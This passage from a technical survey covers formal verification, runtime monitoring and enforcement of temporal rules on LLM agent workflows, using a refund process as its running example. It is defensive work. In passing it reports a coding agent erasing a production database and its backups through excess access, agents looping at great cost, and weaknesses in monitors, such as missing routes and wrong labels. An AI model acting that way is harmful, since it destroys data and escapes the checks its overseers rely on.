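R2 needs a different stopping condition, because waiting alone does not violate it. For finite traces, the checker looks for a pair in which the case has ended while a request is still waiting. This check misses an agent that keeps asking the customer for more documents, because such a case never ends. A checker for infinite runs would also look for a loop that the agent can repeat forever while the request waits. The counterexample would be a path to the loop followed by the loop.

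A counterexample can also help an agent correct its own plan. The system by Nikolaou and colleagues checks each plan before any tool runs. If a plan fails, a program describes the offending path in words and prompts the language model to repair the plan. The system then checks the new plan, repeating the process until a plan passes or it reaches the repair limit. In one test, the user told a security agent to skip the approval before disconnecting a computer from the network because time was short. Claude Haiku 4.5's plan failed the check, as did the bad plans in the three other tests of this kind.

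### Labelling states for R4

R4, AG EF *closed*, requires a different procedure because it concerns what remains possible. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm for CTL that labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold there, starting with the smallest part and working outwards.

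This example uses the graph without the shortcut, and the agent can again *escalate* a case after assessment to a queue that nobody empties. To find where EF *closed* holds, the algorithm works backwards from *close*, as in the earlier check of the refund net. It labels any step that has an arrow to a labelled step, and repeats this until it can add no more labels. Every step except *escalate* gets the label.

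The AG part uses the same backward search a second time, because AG φ means ¬EF¬φ:

| Part of the formula | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| closed | close |
| EF closed | everywhere except escalate |
| ¬EF closed | escalate |
| EF ¬EF closed | start, receive, authenticate, assess, escalate |
| AG EF closed | approve, pay, reject, close |

The start is missing from the last row, so R4 fails. The table also shows that a case can no longer get stuck once the agent has paid, rejected or obtained approval.

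The checker can return ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, escalate⟩ as a counterexample to R4, but to confirm that R4 fails, readers also have to check in the graph that no arrow leads out of the queue. For R1, the path ⟨receive, assess, pay⟩ is enough to show the failure without the graph.

Clarke and colleagues showed that their algorithm runs in time linear in both the length of the formula and the size of the state graph. Parallel steps and data can make that graph enormous, but the graphs of ordinary business processes have turned out to be manageable.

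### Speed on industrial process models

*Analysis on demand* (Fahland et al., 2011) checked 735 industrial process models from financial services, telecommunications and other areas for soundness. It counted a model as sound if it had neither deadlocks nor the joining error that made the faulty refund net pay a customer twice.

The study compared three methods. One was Woflan, a tool for verifying business processes, and another was LoLA, a general model checker for Petri nets. The third divided each diagram into fragments with a single entry and a single exit and analysed them separately. A check took only a few milliseconds, so a modelling program can run it while someone is still drawing the process.

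Finding an error quickly doesn't help a designer much if they can't interpret it. *Instantaneous, Comprehensible, and Fixable Soundness Checking of Realistic BPMN Models* (Kräuter, Stünkel and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that explains errors and suggests corrections, returning its results in under half a second.

### Graphs from agent frameworks

Agent workflows are usually written as program code, so a checker first has to extract a graph of the steps and the arrows between them. Agentproof, by Xavier and colleagues, does this for the LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK frameworks. In LangGraph, the developer adds steps and arrows explicitly, while in CrewAI the arrows follow from a list of tasks and a setting for their order. Agentproof converts both into the same kind of graph.

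Agentproof then runs six structural checks. Two require that the start lead to every exit and that every reachable step have a path to some exit (R4). A third looks for steps other than exits that have no outgoing arrow. The others require that all arrows out of a routing step carry conditions, that every tool step declare its tools, and, if the user asks for it, that the graph contain a human step. Agentproof can also compile temporal rules into automata and search the product, as in the R1 example.

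The researchers' 18 test workflows have 5 to 12 steps each. Five have structural defects, and ten have no human step. On artificial graphs with 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about a tenth of a second. That time doesn't include checking temporal rules, where the largest product tested had only 24 states.

Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers do not measure how common such defects are, because they inserted the defects deliberately. The test shows that the tool finds the kinds of defect its makers had in mind. They also judged some of the ten workflows without a human step to be harmless, since the work carried little risk.

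The human check is also weak, because a workflow passes if it has a human step anywhere, even if payments never go through it. Agentproof's optional stricter version deletes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool. In the refund graph one does, because the agent can go from *assess* to *pay* without approval. For LangGraph, however, Agentproof recognises human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would mistake the shop's *approve* step for a language model step.

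The researchers also wrote 15 temporal policies, all of which fit the tool's small rule language. R1 does not fit, because the language allows "not" only in rules that forbid something altogether. One policy is meant to ensure that people approve software before its release, but it reads "deploy → F approve", which puts the approval after the release. This is the same confusion as between Duty and Gate in the refund policy. By the paper's definition, the rule fails only when a second release comes before any approval, so an agent that releases the software once and never asks for approval passes.

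In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs. About three quarters of these bugs could not be detected from the arrows in the workflow graph alone. For instance, two parallel steps may write to the same field without a rule for merging their results. In the refund process, a successful assessment could then overwrite the record of a failed identity check, even though the graph looks correct.

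Their tool, APSIS, adds labels for such behaviour to the graph and searches it for twelve kinds of bug. They tested it on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each:

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validation | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a code analyser, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
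| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

Without the behavioural labels, APSIS flagged only half of the faulty workflows. The 84% figure may overstate how well it works, since the test included only bugs that leave a recognisable trace in the workflow before it runs. Its results on 21 open-source projects are more convincing. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in them, and the maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

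Simple checks can find some expensive bugs. Chen and colleagues describe an incident in which two agents kept passing work back and forth, and a single run cost $47,000 instead of less than $50. They illustrate the flaw with a loop that has no arrow to an exit. Testing R4 would detect such a loop before the first run.

### Choices nobody can predict

A workflow can be verified before it runs even if its next step depends on a language model, which can make different choices for the same request on different days. The search for a violation of R1 followed the arrows to *pay*, *reject* and *approve* without predicting which one the agent would take after assessment. The result therefore covers every choice in the graph, however rarely the agent makes it. Computer scientists call this treating the choice as nondeterministic. Chen and colleagues treat routing decisions this way, and *AgentVerify*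 treats the whole language model this way.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply the idea without relying on a workflow graph to limit the agent. They represent the AI as a procedure with no content that can return any action of a given type, such as *pay* with any order number and amount. What they verify is the software that receives these actions and decides what to execute. Let $s_i$ be that software's state, $a_i$ the action the AI proposes, and $e_i$ what the software actually does, which may be nothing. The theorem states that a policy $\Pi$ holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions:

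$$\forall a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots\ \ \forall i:\quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

For R1, Π would require that if $e_i$ is a payment, $s_i$ already records an authentication. The proof first shows that a simplified model of the software obeys the policy whatever the AI proposes. It then shows that each step of the real software matches a step of the model with the same action, in a way that preserves the policy. By induction, the real software never breaks the policy, however long the run. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to carry out such a proof for PocketFlow, a small agent framework.

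A proof of this kind needs something that limits what happens after the agent chooses a tool call. If the shop's software executes every call, an accurate model allows any tool to follow any other. The checker then correctly returns ⟨receive, pay⟩ as a counterexample to R1.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition, and assumes that the language model can achieve the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. The proof assistant Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. This finds incoherent instructions, such as a step that refers to a data field nobody has created. In tests on programming problems and questions about AI papers, workflows that passed the check did about 12% better on average than those that failed. The check can't rule out an agent that pays when its instructions tell it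 to authenticate, because it assumes that the agent carries out each step correctly. The system can only look for such failures later, in the records of actual runs.

### False alarms

Allowing every choice also produces counterexamples that can't happen. Suppose the shop's software opens the shortcut from *receive* to *assess* only for customers who have logged in through its portal. If the graph leaves out this condition, the checker reports ⟨receive, assess, pay⟩. The developer can correct the model by recording the portal login as an authentication event on that route. The product then reaches *assess* in the "safe" state, and the checker correctly stops reporting the path.

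Loops cause a similar problem. Nikolaou and colleagues model a loop as able to repeat or stop at any point, which keeps the model finite however many times the real plan repeats it. They note that this can block safe plans. For example, if a plan authenticates each listed customer in a loop and then pays them all, the model includes a run that skips the loop and goes straight to payment.

Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often ignoring branch conditions causes false alarms, so the rate in practice is unclear. The 8% rate for APSIS comes from workflows that developers had just corrected, often by changing exactly what the tool looks for, so other workflows could have a different rate. A team that gets many false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms, including real ones. Refining the model is safer than deleting the rule, as long as the software enforces the conditions the developer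 adds.

### Tools and routes missing from the model

An arrow missing from the graph can make a proof worthless, which is worse than the time wasted on a false alarm. Suppose the refund agent also has a general tool for editing orders, and setting an order's status to "refunded" triggers a bank transfer. If the graph has only one payment step, the checker can prove R1 even though the agent can still pay customers through the order tool. The shop therefore has to list every way money can leave its account, including through tools whose names don't mention payment.

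Moon and Varshney state this assumption explicitly and call it effect exclusivity: every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the interface they verified. Their theorem doesn't cover a bug in the operating system, for example, so they also recommend running the agent in a sandbox. Excess permissions are a more ordinary way to break the assumption. Chen and colleagues describe how a coding agent, while trying to fix a configuration error, erased a company's production database and its backups within seconds. The agent's credential gave it far more access than it needed, and nobody had to confirm the deletion.

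Extraction can also miss routes, such as when a program computes the name of the next step while it runs. APSIS works out all possible targets where it can and treats the rest as unsafe, so the developer gets a warning instead of a false proof. Agentproof's extractors found every step and arrow in 27 small test cases. But Xavier and colleagues built those cases from simplified stand-ins for the frameworks and have not measured how well the extractors handle the variety of real code.

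Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the arrows during a run. For example, a supervising agent might add a "goodwill" agent with its own payment tool halfway through a case. The earlier proof no longer applies, so the software has to check the new graph before accepting the change. For cases already under way, the search must start from the current pair of workflow step and automaton state. If the customer has passed authentication, the automaton for R1 is already in its "safe" state, but otherwise the case could now reach a payment through the new agent.

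Even a complete graph lacks facts that emerge only during the run. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce the security policies of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that checks each tool call just before it runs. They could fully express 22 of the 28 policies as checks on the plan. The rest depended on information such as who can read a shared file at that moment. On 97 ordinary tasks without attacks, nine passed only under the advance checks and seven only under CaMeL's. Most of these disagreements arose because CaMeL blocked a call based on information that no plan could have contained.

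## Monitoring a run as it happens

A monitor doesn't need a model of the agent, because it checks only the current run. But that run is unfinished, so whether it satisfies a rule may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

### Why true and false are not enough

Suppose a refund case has the trace ⟨receive, assess⟩ so far. R1, "no payment before authentication", holds on this trace, but a payment next would break it. R1 also holds on ⟨receive, authenticate⟩, where no later event can break it. If a monitor reports "true" for both cases, the shop can't tell which one it still has to watch.

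Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts instead. For a formula $\varphi$ and the finite trace $u$ so far:

$$
[u \models \varphi] =
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if every infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\
\text{false} & \text{if no infinite continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\
\text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise}
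\end{cases}
$$

As Bauer and colleagues point out, this definition makes the monitor report a violation as early as possible. For example, R1 becomes false as soon as an unauthenticated payment occurs. Once the verdict is true or false, it can't change, so the monitor can stop checking that rule.

For some rules, a monitor never reaches a verdict. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses the existing term "ugly" for a trace after which no further events can produce a verdict of true or false. Every trace is ugly for R2, including the empty one, because another decision or another request can always follow. A three-valued monitor for R2 therefore reports "inconclusive" for as long as it runs.

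### Four statuses for cases that end

The shop would at least like to know whether a request is waiting right now. Because refund cases end, the monitor can also evaluate each rule as if the case ended with the latest event. Combining that answer with what later events could change gives four statuses. Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, define them for finite traces by adapting an earlier version for infinite ones:

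| Status | If the case ended now | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | the rule holds | no continuation can break it |
| currently satisfied | the rule holds | some continuation breaks it |
| currently violated | the rule fails | some continuation satisfies it |
| permanently violated | the rule fails | no continuation can satisfy it |

The compliant refund produces these results:

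| Latest event | R1, three verdicts | R1, four statuses | R2, three verdicts | R2, four statuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | inconclusive | currently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| receive | inconclusive | currently satisfied | inconclusive | currently violated |
| authenticate | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently violated |
| assess | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently violated |
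| pay | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
| close | true | permanently satisfied | inconclusive | currently satisfied |

In the refund without authentication, R1 changes from currently satisfied to permanently violated when the agent pays.

After *close*, R2 is still only currently satisfied, because its formula allows another request in the same case. The software therefore has to send the monitor a separate signal that the case is over. The monitor then treats "currently satisfied" as compliant and "currently violated" as a violation.

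Every refund case has the status "currently violated" for R2 while its request is pending, so that status would make a poor alarm. A dashboard should show it as work still to do.

### Colouring the states of an automaton

One way to compute these statuses is to translate each rule into an automaton before the run and give every state one of four colours. The colour depends on whether the state is accepting, meaning the rule would hold if the case ended there, and on which other states the automaton can still reach from it.

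R1's automaton has the same three states as in the model-checking example, "waiting", "safe" and "violated". Here "waiting" and "safe" are the accepting states, whereas "violated" was the accepting state in that example because it used the negated rule. R2's automaton has only two states, "no open request" and "open request".

| Rule | State | Accepting? | Can it still reach the opposite kind of state? | Colour |
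|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | waiting | yes | yes, through *pay* | currently satisfied |
| R1 | safe | yes | no | permanently satisfied |
| R1 | violated | no | no | permanently violated |
| R2 | no open request | yes | yes, through *receive* | currently satisfied |
| R2 | open request | no | yes, through *pay* or *reject* | currently violated |

During the run, the monitor follows one arrow per event and reports the colour of the state it reaches. It can also list the steps whose arrows lead to a permanently violated state, such as *pay* from R1's "waiting" state.

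Maggi, Montali and colleagues introduced coloured automata as a practical technique in *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*. De Giacomo and colleagues later proved the technique correct in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*. They showed that automata built separately for the four statuses would have the same states and arrows and differ only in their accepting states, so a single automaton with four colours contains the same information.

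### Rewriting the formula after each event

The other method, formula progression, needs no automaton. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into a formula that the rest of the trace has to satisfy. For an event $e$, the main rewriting rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{prg}(a, e) &= \text{true if } e \text{ is } a, \text{ otherwise false}\\
\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf{X}\varphi, e) &= \varphi\\
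\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf{F}\varphi, e) &= \mathrm{prg}(\varphi, e) \vee \mathsf{F}\varphi\\
\mathrm{prg}(\mathsf{G}\varphi, e) &= \mathrm{prg}(\varphi, e) \wedge \mathsf{G}\varphi\\
\mathrm{prg}(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi, e) &= \mathrm{prg}(\psi, e) \vee \big(\mathrm{prg}(\varphi, e) \wedge \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites each part separately. Weak until follows the same pattern as U.

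When the request arrives, R2, which is G(receive → F(pay ∨ reject)), becomes

$$\mathrm{prg}(\text{R2}, receive) = \mathsf{F}(pay \vee reject) \wedge \text{R2}$$

The first part is the new duty to decide this request, and the second keeps the rule in force for later requests. The whole case looks like this:

| Event | What remains of R2 | What remains of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| receive | F(pay ∨ reject) ∧ R2 | R1 |
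| authenticate | F(pay ∨ reject) ∧ R2 | true |
| assess | F(pay ∨ reject) ∧ R2 | true |
| pay | R2 | true |
| close | R2 | true |

If the remaining formula is "true" or "false", that is the verdict. Otherwise the three-valued verdict is "inconclusive". For R1 and R2, the monitor can get the four statuses by also evaluating the remaining formula as if no more events came. Under that assumption, an outstanding F fails and a G holds, so R2 is currently violated while the request waits and currently satisfied after the payment.

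Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for monitoring LLM agents, partly because people can read the remaining formula. For example, "F(pay ∨ reject)" means that a payment or rejection is still outstanding. The operator can also add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding an automaton. But a rule added during a case starts without any history. If the shop adds R1 after the customer has authenticated, the software must replay the earlier events through it, or the monitor will treat the next payment as unauthenticated.

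Progression can miss a verdict. Suppose the remaining formula is F survey ∧ G ¬survey, which both requires and forbids a survey. After any event other than *survey*, the rewriting rules return the same formula, so the monitor keeps reporting "inconclusive" even though no continuation can satisfy it. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge such gaps but cite Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone's view that they seldom occur in real specifications. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) notes that Bauer and Falcone claimed without proof that progression is equivalent to the three-valued semantics. The shop can close the gap by checking after each event whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, but this takes more computation.

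### When two rules conflict

Such contradictions can easily arise when different departments write the rules. Suppose every payment must lead to a survey, and a case must not contain both a survey and a customer's request not to be contacted. In Declare these rules are response(*a*, *b*) and not co-existence(*b*, *c*), where *a* is *pay*, *b* is *survey* and *c* is *opt out*. Consider the trace ⟨c, a⟩, in which the customer opts out and the agent then pays:

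| Latest event | response(a, b) | not co-existence(b, c) | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| c: opt out | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| a: pay | currently violated | currently satisfied | permanently violated |

After the payment, the first rule requires a survey and the second forbids one. The agent can still satisfy either rule alone, but not both. A monitor that tracks the rules separately won't detect the conflict until the agent sends a survey or the case ends. To detect it at the payment, the monitor also needs an automaton for all the rules joined by "and".

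Maggi and colleagues call a group of rules like this a conflicting set. No single rule in it is permanently violated, but the rules can no longer all be satisfied together, and dropping any one of them ends the conflict. In their ship-monitoring example, a moored ship must use its engine at some point, and no ship may use both engine and sails. If a moored ship sets sail, the two rules conflict, although neither is permanently violated yet.

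The joint automaton can also warn the shop before the conflict occurs. Once the customer has opted out, *pay* leads to a permanently violated state, so the monitor lists it as forbidden. An agent that obeyed this warning would refuse the customer's payment to avoid a conflict over a survey. The monitor applies the rules correctly, but the shop needs to decide which rule matters more.

### Rules about the status of other rules

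De Giacomo and colleagues let the shop write that decision as a metaconstraint, a rule that refers to the status of another rule. For instance, the shop can require the opt-out rule to hold when it and the survey rule can no longer both hold.

Metaconstraints can also restrict when a step may happen. For example, the shop could forbid *close* while R2 is currently violated. The monitor would then list *close* as forbidden as soon as the request comes in, rather than only reporting the failure of ⟨receive, assess, close⟩ when the end-of-case signal arrives.

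A third use is a duty that arises once somebody breaks another rule, such as the supervisor's review after an unauthenticated payment. In LDLf, the extension of LTLf with regular expressions, the metaconstraint is

$$[\text{R1 is permanently violated}]\ \to\ \langle\rho\rangle\,\mathsf{F}\,review$$

where ρ is a pattern that matches exactly the traces on which R1 is permanently violated:

$$\rho = (\neg authenticate \wedge \neg pay)^*;\ pay;\ true^*$$

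The pattern ensures that the review comes after the breach. The metaconstraint starts as currently satisfied. If the customer authenticates, it becomes permanently satisfied, since R1 can no longer fail. If the agent pays without authentication, the metaconstraint becomes currently violated, and the later review makes it permanently satisfied.

R1′, the repair rule from the discussion of Declare, has much the same effect, but its author had to work out by hand which event breaks R1. De Giacomo and colleagues derive ρ automatically from R1's automaton, so the same template works for rules where it is harder to see what breaks them. They need LDLf because LTLf can't in general describe the traces that can still be extended to satisfy an LTLf formula. The metaconstraint is an ordinary LDLf formula, so software can turn it into a coloured automaton as it would any other.

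### Labelling events with a language model

A monitor for R1 can read the tool calls directly, but a monitor for a rule about what the agent promises customers must extract events from the agent's messages. Alamdari and colleagues propose TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) for such cases. At each step, a labelling function, which can be a language model, takes the text and labels which atomic propositions are true. TRAC then applies the rules to those labels by progression. TRAC also stores the steps at which a formula changed, as evidence for its verdict.

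TRAC is provably sound if its labels are perfect, meaning that the labelling function assigns every relevant proposition and never a wrong one. If TRAC then reports "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. Even with perfect labels, TRAC may not report every violation, because progression can miss some.

In practice, a single wrong label can affect the rest of a case. If the language model mistakes "please confirm your identity" for a completed authentication, R1 becomes "true" and the monitor does not check any later payments in that case.

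The researchers tested TRAC on logs of LLM agents in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Example of a rule | Accuracy of six labelling models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | deliver 20 packages by truck | deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | cook a meal | examine each item right after taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | measure with a thermometer | go through a door right after opening it | 98–99% |

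The alternative was an LLM judge, which read the whole log and the rules in plain English and listed the violations. The comparison used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most violations and raises few false alarms. TRAC with an LLM as labeller consistently scored highest. Even with small labelling models (the smallest was Qwen 2.5 7B), it beat the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble reasoning about order rather than recognising events.

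This comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because the correct answers came from running TRAC's own monitor on perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose them by counting repeated violations differently.

That risk arises because the version of the monitor in these experiments restarts a rule after every verdict, including "satisfied", so that it can find more than one violation. With R1 as written here, the authentication would satisfy the rule, the monitor would restart it, and the payment two events later would count as unauthenticated. To avoid this, the shop would have to use a state that stays true, as in G(pay → authenticated). This rule never reaches the verdict "satisfied", so the monitor restarts it only after a violation.

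A second set of experiments avoided this problem by asking models only whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. The traces consisted of random sentences about animals, shapes, colours and numbers, so recognising events was trivial and the models could not guess what usually comes next. The simple rule was "A happens, and later B happens", and the complex one was a tree of 16 alternative sequences.

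| What increased | Smaller models, simple rule | Frontier models, simple rule | Frontier models, complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance between A and B, from 1 to 1,000 steps | declined from about 10 steps, to near chance | stayed accurate | declined |
| number of rules, from 1 to 20 | declined | mostly held up | declined |
| number of propositions at each step | declined | stayed accurate | declined |

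Rewording the rules more precisely or adding the LTL formula did not reliably improve accuracy. Newer models probably do better, and the models tested could not use tools. A model that can run code could run a monitor itself, which would divide the work as Alamdari and colleagues recommend.

### Predicting a violation

TRAC can also look ahead. The software samples several possible continuations of the agent's run, three steps long in the experiments, and runs the monitor on each. The share that breaks a rule is the estimated risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the software intervenes in one of three ways:

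- It samples five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English and tells the agent to comply.
- It takes the next output from a copy of the same model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In 40 runs per method, at least one of these interventions reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, without a significant loss in task performance. This doesn't show that each method works everywhere, so a business would have to test which one suits its agent. The researchers also chose models that break rules fairly often, so there was more room for improvement than with a model that rarely breaks them.

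The prediction assumes that the agent receives no new input during the sampled steps. That is reasonable for an agent working alone, but in a refund conversation the next violation may depend on what the customer writes. The prediction is also only an estimate, whereas software can test R1 exactly just before each payment and block the tool call if the test fails.

### Measuring how far a finished case deviates

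A verdict of "violated" doesn't show how much of a case went wrong. Process mining tools often answer this for finished cases with an alignment, which matches the trace to the most similar complete route through the workflow model. For the refund without authentication, the best match is:

| Trace | receive | – | assess | pay | close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | receive | authenticate | assess | pay | close |

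Each dash is a deviation, either a step that the model requires and the trace lacks, or an event in the trace that the model doesn't allow at that point. In the simplest version every deviation costs 1, and the software searches for the alignment with the lowest total cost. A common score, called fitness, divides this cost by the cost of matching nothing at all:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{events in the trace} + \text{steps in the shortest route}}$$

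Here it is $1 - 1/(4+5)$, or about 0.89. Fitness measures distance from the model, which can differ greatly from harm:

| Trace | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨receive, assess, pay, close⟩ | 1 | 0.89 |
| ⟨receive, authenticate, assess, pay⟩ | 1 | 0.89 |
| ⟨receive, assess, pay, authenticate, close⟩ | 2 | 0.80 |

An alignment penalizes forgetting to close a case as much as paying someone without authenticating them. Authenticating too late gets a larger penalty than never authenticating, because the alignment has to remove the late event as well as insert an earlier one. The shop can raise the penalty for a missing authentication, but it should still check R1 separately. Alignments are more useful for finding where cases usually depart from the intended process.

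### Agents without a common order of events

All these methods assume that the events form a single sequence. If several agents on different computers share the refund work, there may be no such sequence, because their clocks can disagree and their messages can arrive late. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) addresses this by constructing three-valued monitors that give the same verdict for any two sequences that differ only in the order of independent events.

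An agent making a decision during a run needs to know which events it can take into account. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) uses causality to determine this. An event is causally visible to an agent if the agent performed it earlier, or if information about it could have reached the agent through a chain of messages. In Bollig's example, one agent in a software team tests a patch and another decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the merging agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the message about it is still on its way when the merging agent decides. A log sorted by sending time would show the failure before the merge, although the merging agent could not have known about it.

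The refund process can have the same problem. Suppose an identity agent confirms a customer and informs the payment agent, then revokes the confirmation because someone reports the account stolen. To track what is visible, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts the events it knows of for every agent. The sender attaches its clock to each message, and the receiver keeps the higher of the two counts for each agent.

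| Event | Identity agent's events known | Payment agent's events known |
|---|---|---|
| identity agent confirms the customer | 1 | 0 |
| identity agent sends the result | 2 | 0 |
| payment agent receives the result | 2 | 1 |
| identity agent revokes the confirmation | 3 | 0 |
| identity agent sends an update, which is delayed | 4 | 0 |
| payment agent decides whether to pay | 2 | 2 |

When the payment agent decides, it knows of only two events at the identity agent, so the third, the revocation, isn't visible to it.

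Causal Past Logic (CPL) turns this into conditions that an agent evaluates at a branch or loop in its workflow. It has the past operators "previous" and "since", which look back over a single agent's own events. The operator @A(φ) evaluates φ at the latest visible event of agent A, and @A.x reads the value of a variable there. The payment agent's condition could be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&@Identity.case = case\ \wedge\\
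&@Identity\big((status \neq revoked \wedge status \neq pending)\ \mathsf{S}\ status = confirmed\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line requires the latest visible identity check to be for this case. The second requires a confirmation with no visible revocation since. The identity agent sets its status to *pending* whenever it starts a new case, and without the no-revocation requirement, the previous customer's confirmation would count for this one.

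Messages carry the results of these conditions along with the clocks, so the payment agent can evaluate its condition without querying other agents. An older message that arrives after a newer one can't overwrite the newer information. Bollig proved, with a version checked in Lean, that the value each agent computes always matches the formal meaning of the condition at that event. For the software-merging example with four agents, the monitor took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with a longer formula, going from 2 to 32 agents increased the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

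In the stolen-account case, the condition is true, so the payment agent pays. It has followed its rule, but the money may still go to a thief. If the shop considers this risk too high, it has to change the process, for example by having the identity agent lock its status until the payment is complete.

Language models can already write such conditions. Bollig gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two short prose descriptions, three times each, along with a general guide to the software. All six workflows passed their tests. In one run, the model first placed "since" outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's past events. The model found the mistake through tests it had written and corrected the formula.

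## Blocking violations and training agents to comply

To prevent an unauthenticated payment rather than just report it, the software has to check each tool call before executing it and act on the result of that check. Computer scientists call this enforcement.

### What a monitor can achieve by blocking

The simplest mechanism monitors a run and stops it just before a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. The mechanism has no information about future steps, and the run may end at any moment, so it must never let a run reach a point where the rule would fail if nothing else happened. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

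The software can enforce R1 this way by refusing every *pay* call until the customer has authenticated, so the resulting trace satisfies R1 wherever it stops. It can't enforce R2, because a case that ends right after *receive* already violates it. To prevent that, the software would have to block the request itself, but it doesn't control what customers send. It can refuse *close* until the agent has paid or rejected the claim, but it can't make the agent do either. In a similar example from Schneider, the only action a seller may take after a customer pays is to deliver, but the seller can still keep the money and take no action.

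Blocking also works for R3, and for R5 if the software can read the amounts and names involved. It doesn't work for R4, which concerns steps that a case could have taken.

Blocking tool calls can't enforce even some safety properties. A fourteen-day deadline turns R2 into a safety property, but blocking tool calls can't prevent the deadline from passing. Schneider notes that a limit counted in steps would be enforceable, because the mechanism can stop the run before it takes too many. Stopping the run would still leave the customer without a decision.

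Software that refuses every payment enforces R1 perfectly but is useless, so a test of enforcement has to measure how many refunds the agent still completes.

### Delaying and inserting steps

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also hold back an agent's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can report to the agent that each action has succeeded, keep the actions on a list, and execute the whole list once it satisfies the rule, much as databases handle transactions.

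They proved that this method can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties, as long as software can test the property on any finite trace and the empty trace passes. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, including R2, because a run satisfies R2 exactly when it reaches a point with no open request infinitely often.

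For R2, this guarantee does not ensure that the customer gets a decision. If the agent never decides, the monitor never executes the list. The official record then contains no request and so complies with R2, even though the customer sent one and is still waiting.

Delaying also fails when the agent needs a real response. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Similarly, the shop can't delay an identity check whose result the agent needs for its next step.

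Overlapping requests might also make the monitor hold everything back forever. If it treats all the shop's requests as one run, there may never be a moment when none is open. Ligatti and colleagues use overlapping resources to show that "whatever someone opens, someone eventually closes" is not a renewal property. The shop can avoid this problem by monitoring each request as its own case.

Inserting steps is often more practical. On the thirteenth day, for example, the software could pass an undecided case to a manager, but the shop meets its deadline only if the manager then acts. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that advises the agent but leaves the choice to it. If a call is safe but makes no progress, the system executes it and names another call that would make progress. It also blocks the agent's *done* call while the task is incomplete. In the refund process, an agent that tried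 to finish too early would learn that it still has to pay or reject the claim. The agent could still ignore the advice and keep making other calls.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, the system from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks calls while the language model is still generating its output. For the refund process, it would work like this:

1. The shop writes a rule that a successful authentication must come before each payment. The rule can refer to a call's arguments, to the output of earlier calls and to the current contents of the shop's database.
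2. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic.
3. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C looks up the data that the rule needs and adds the call to the trace.
4. Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can be true together, receives the extended trace and the rules.
5. If they can all be true, the call executes. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.

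The translated rule could look like this, where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the trace and *owner* comes from the database:

$$\forall t\,\big(tool_t = pay \to \exists t' < t\ (tool_{t'} = authenticate \wedge output_{t'} = owner(order_t))\big)$$

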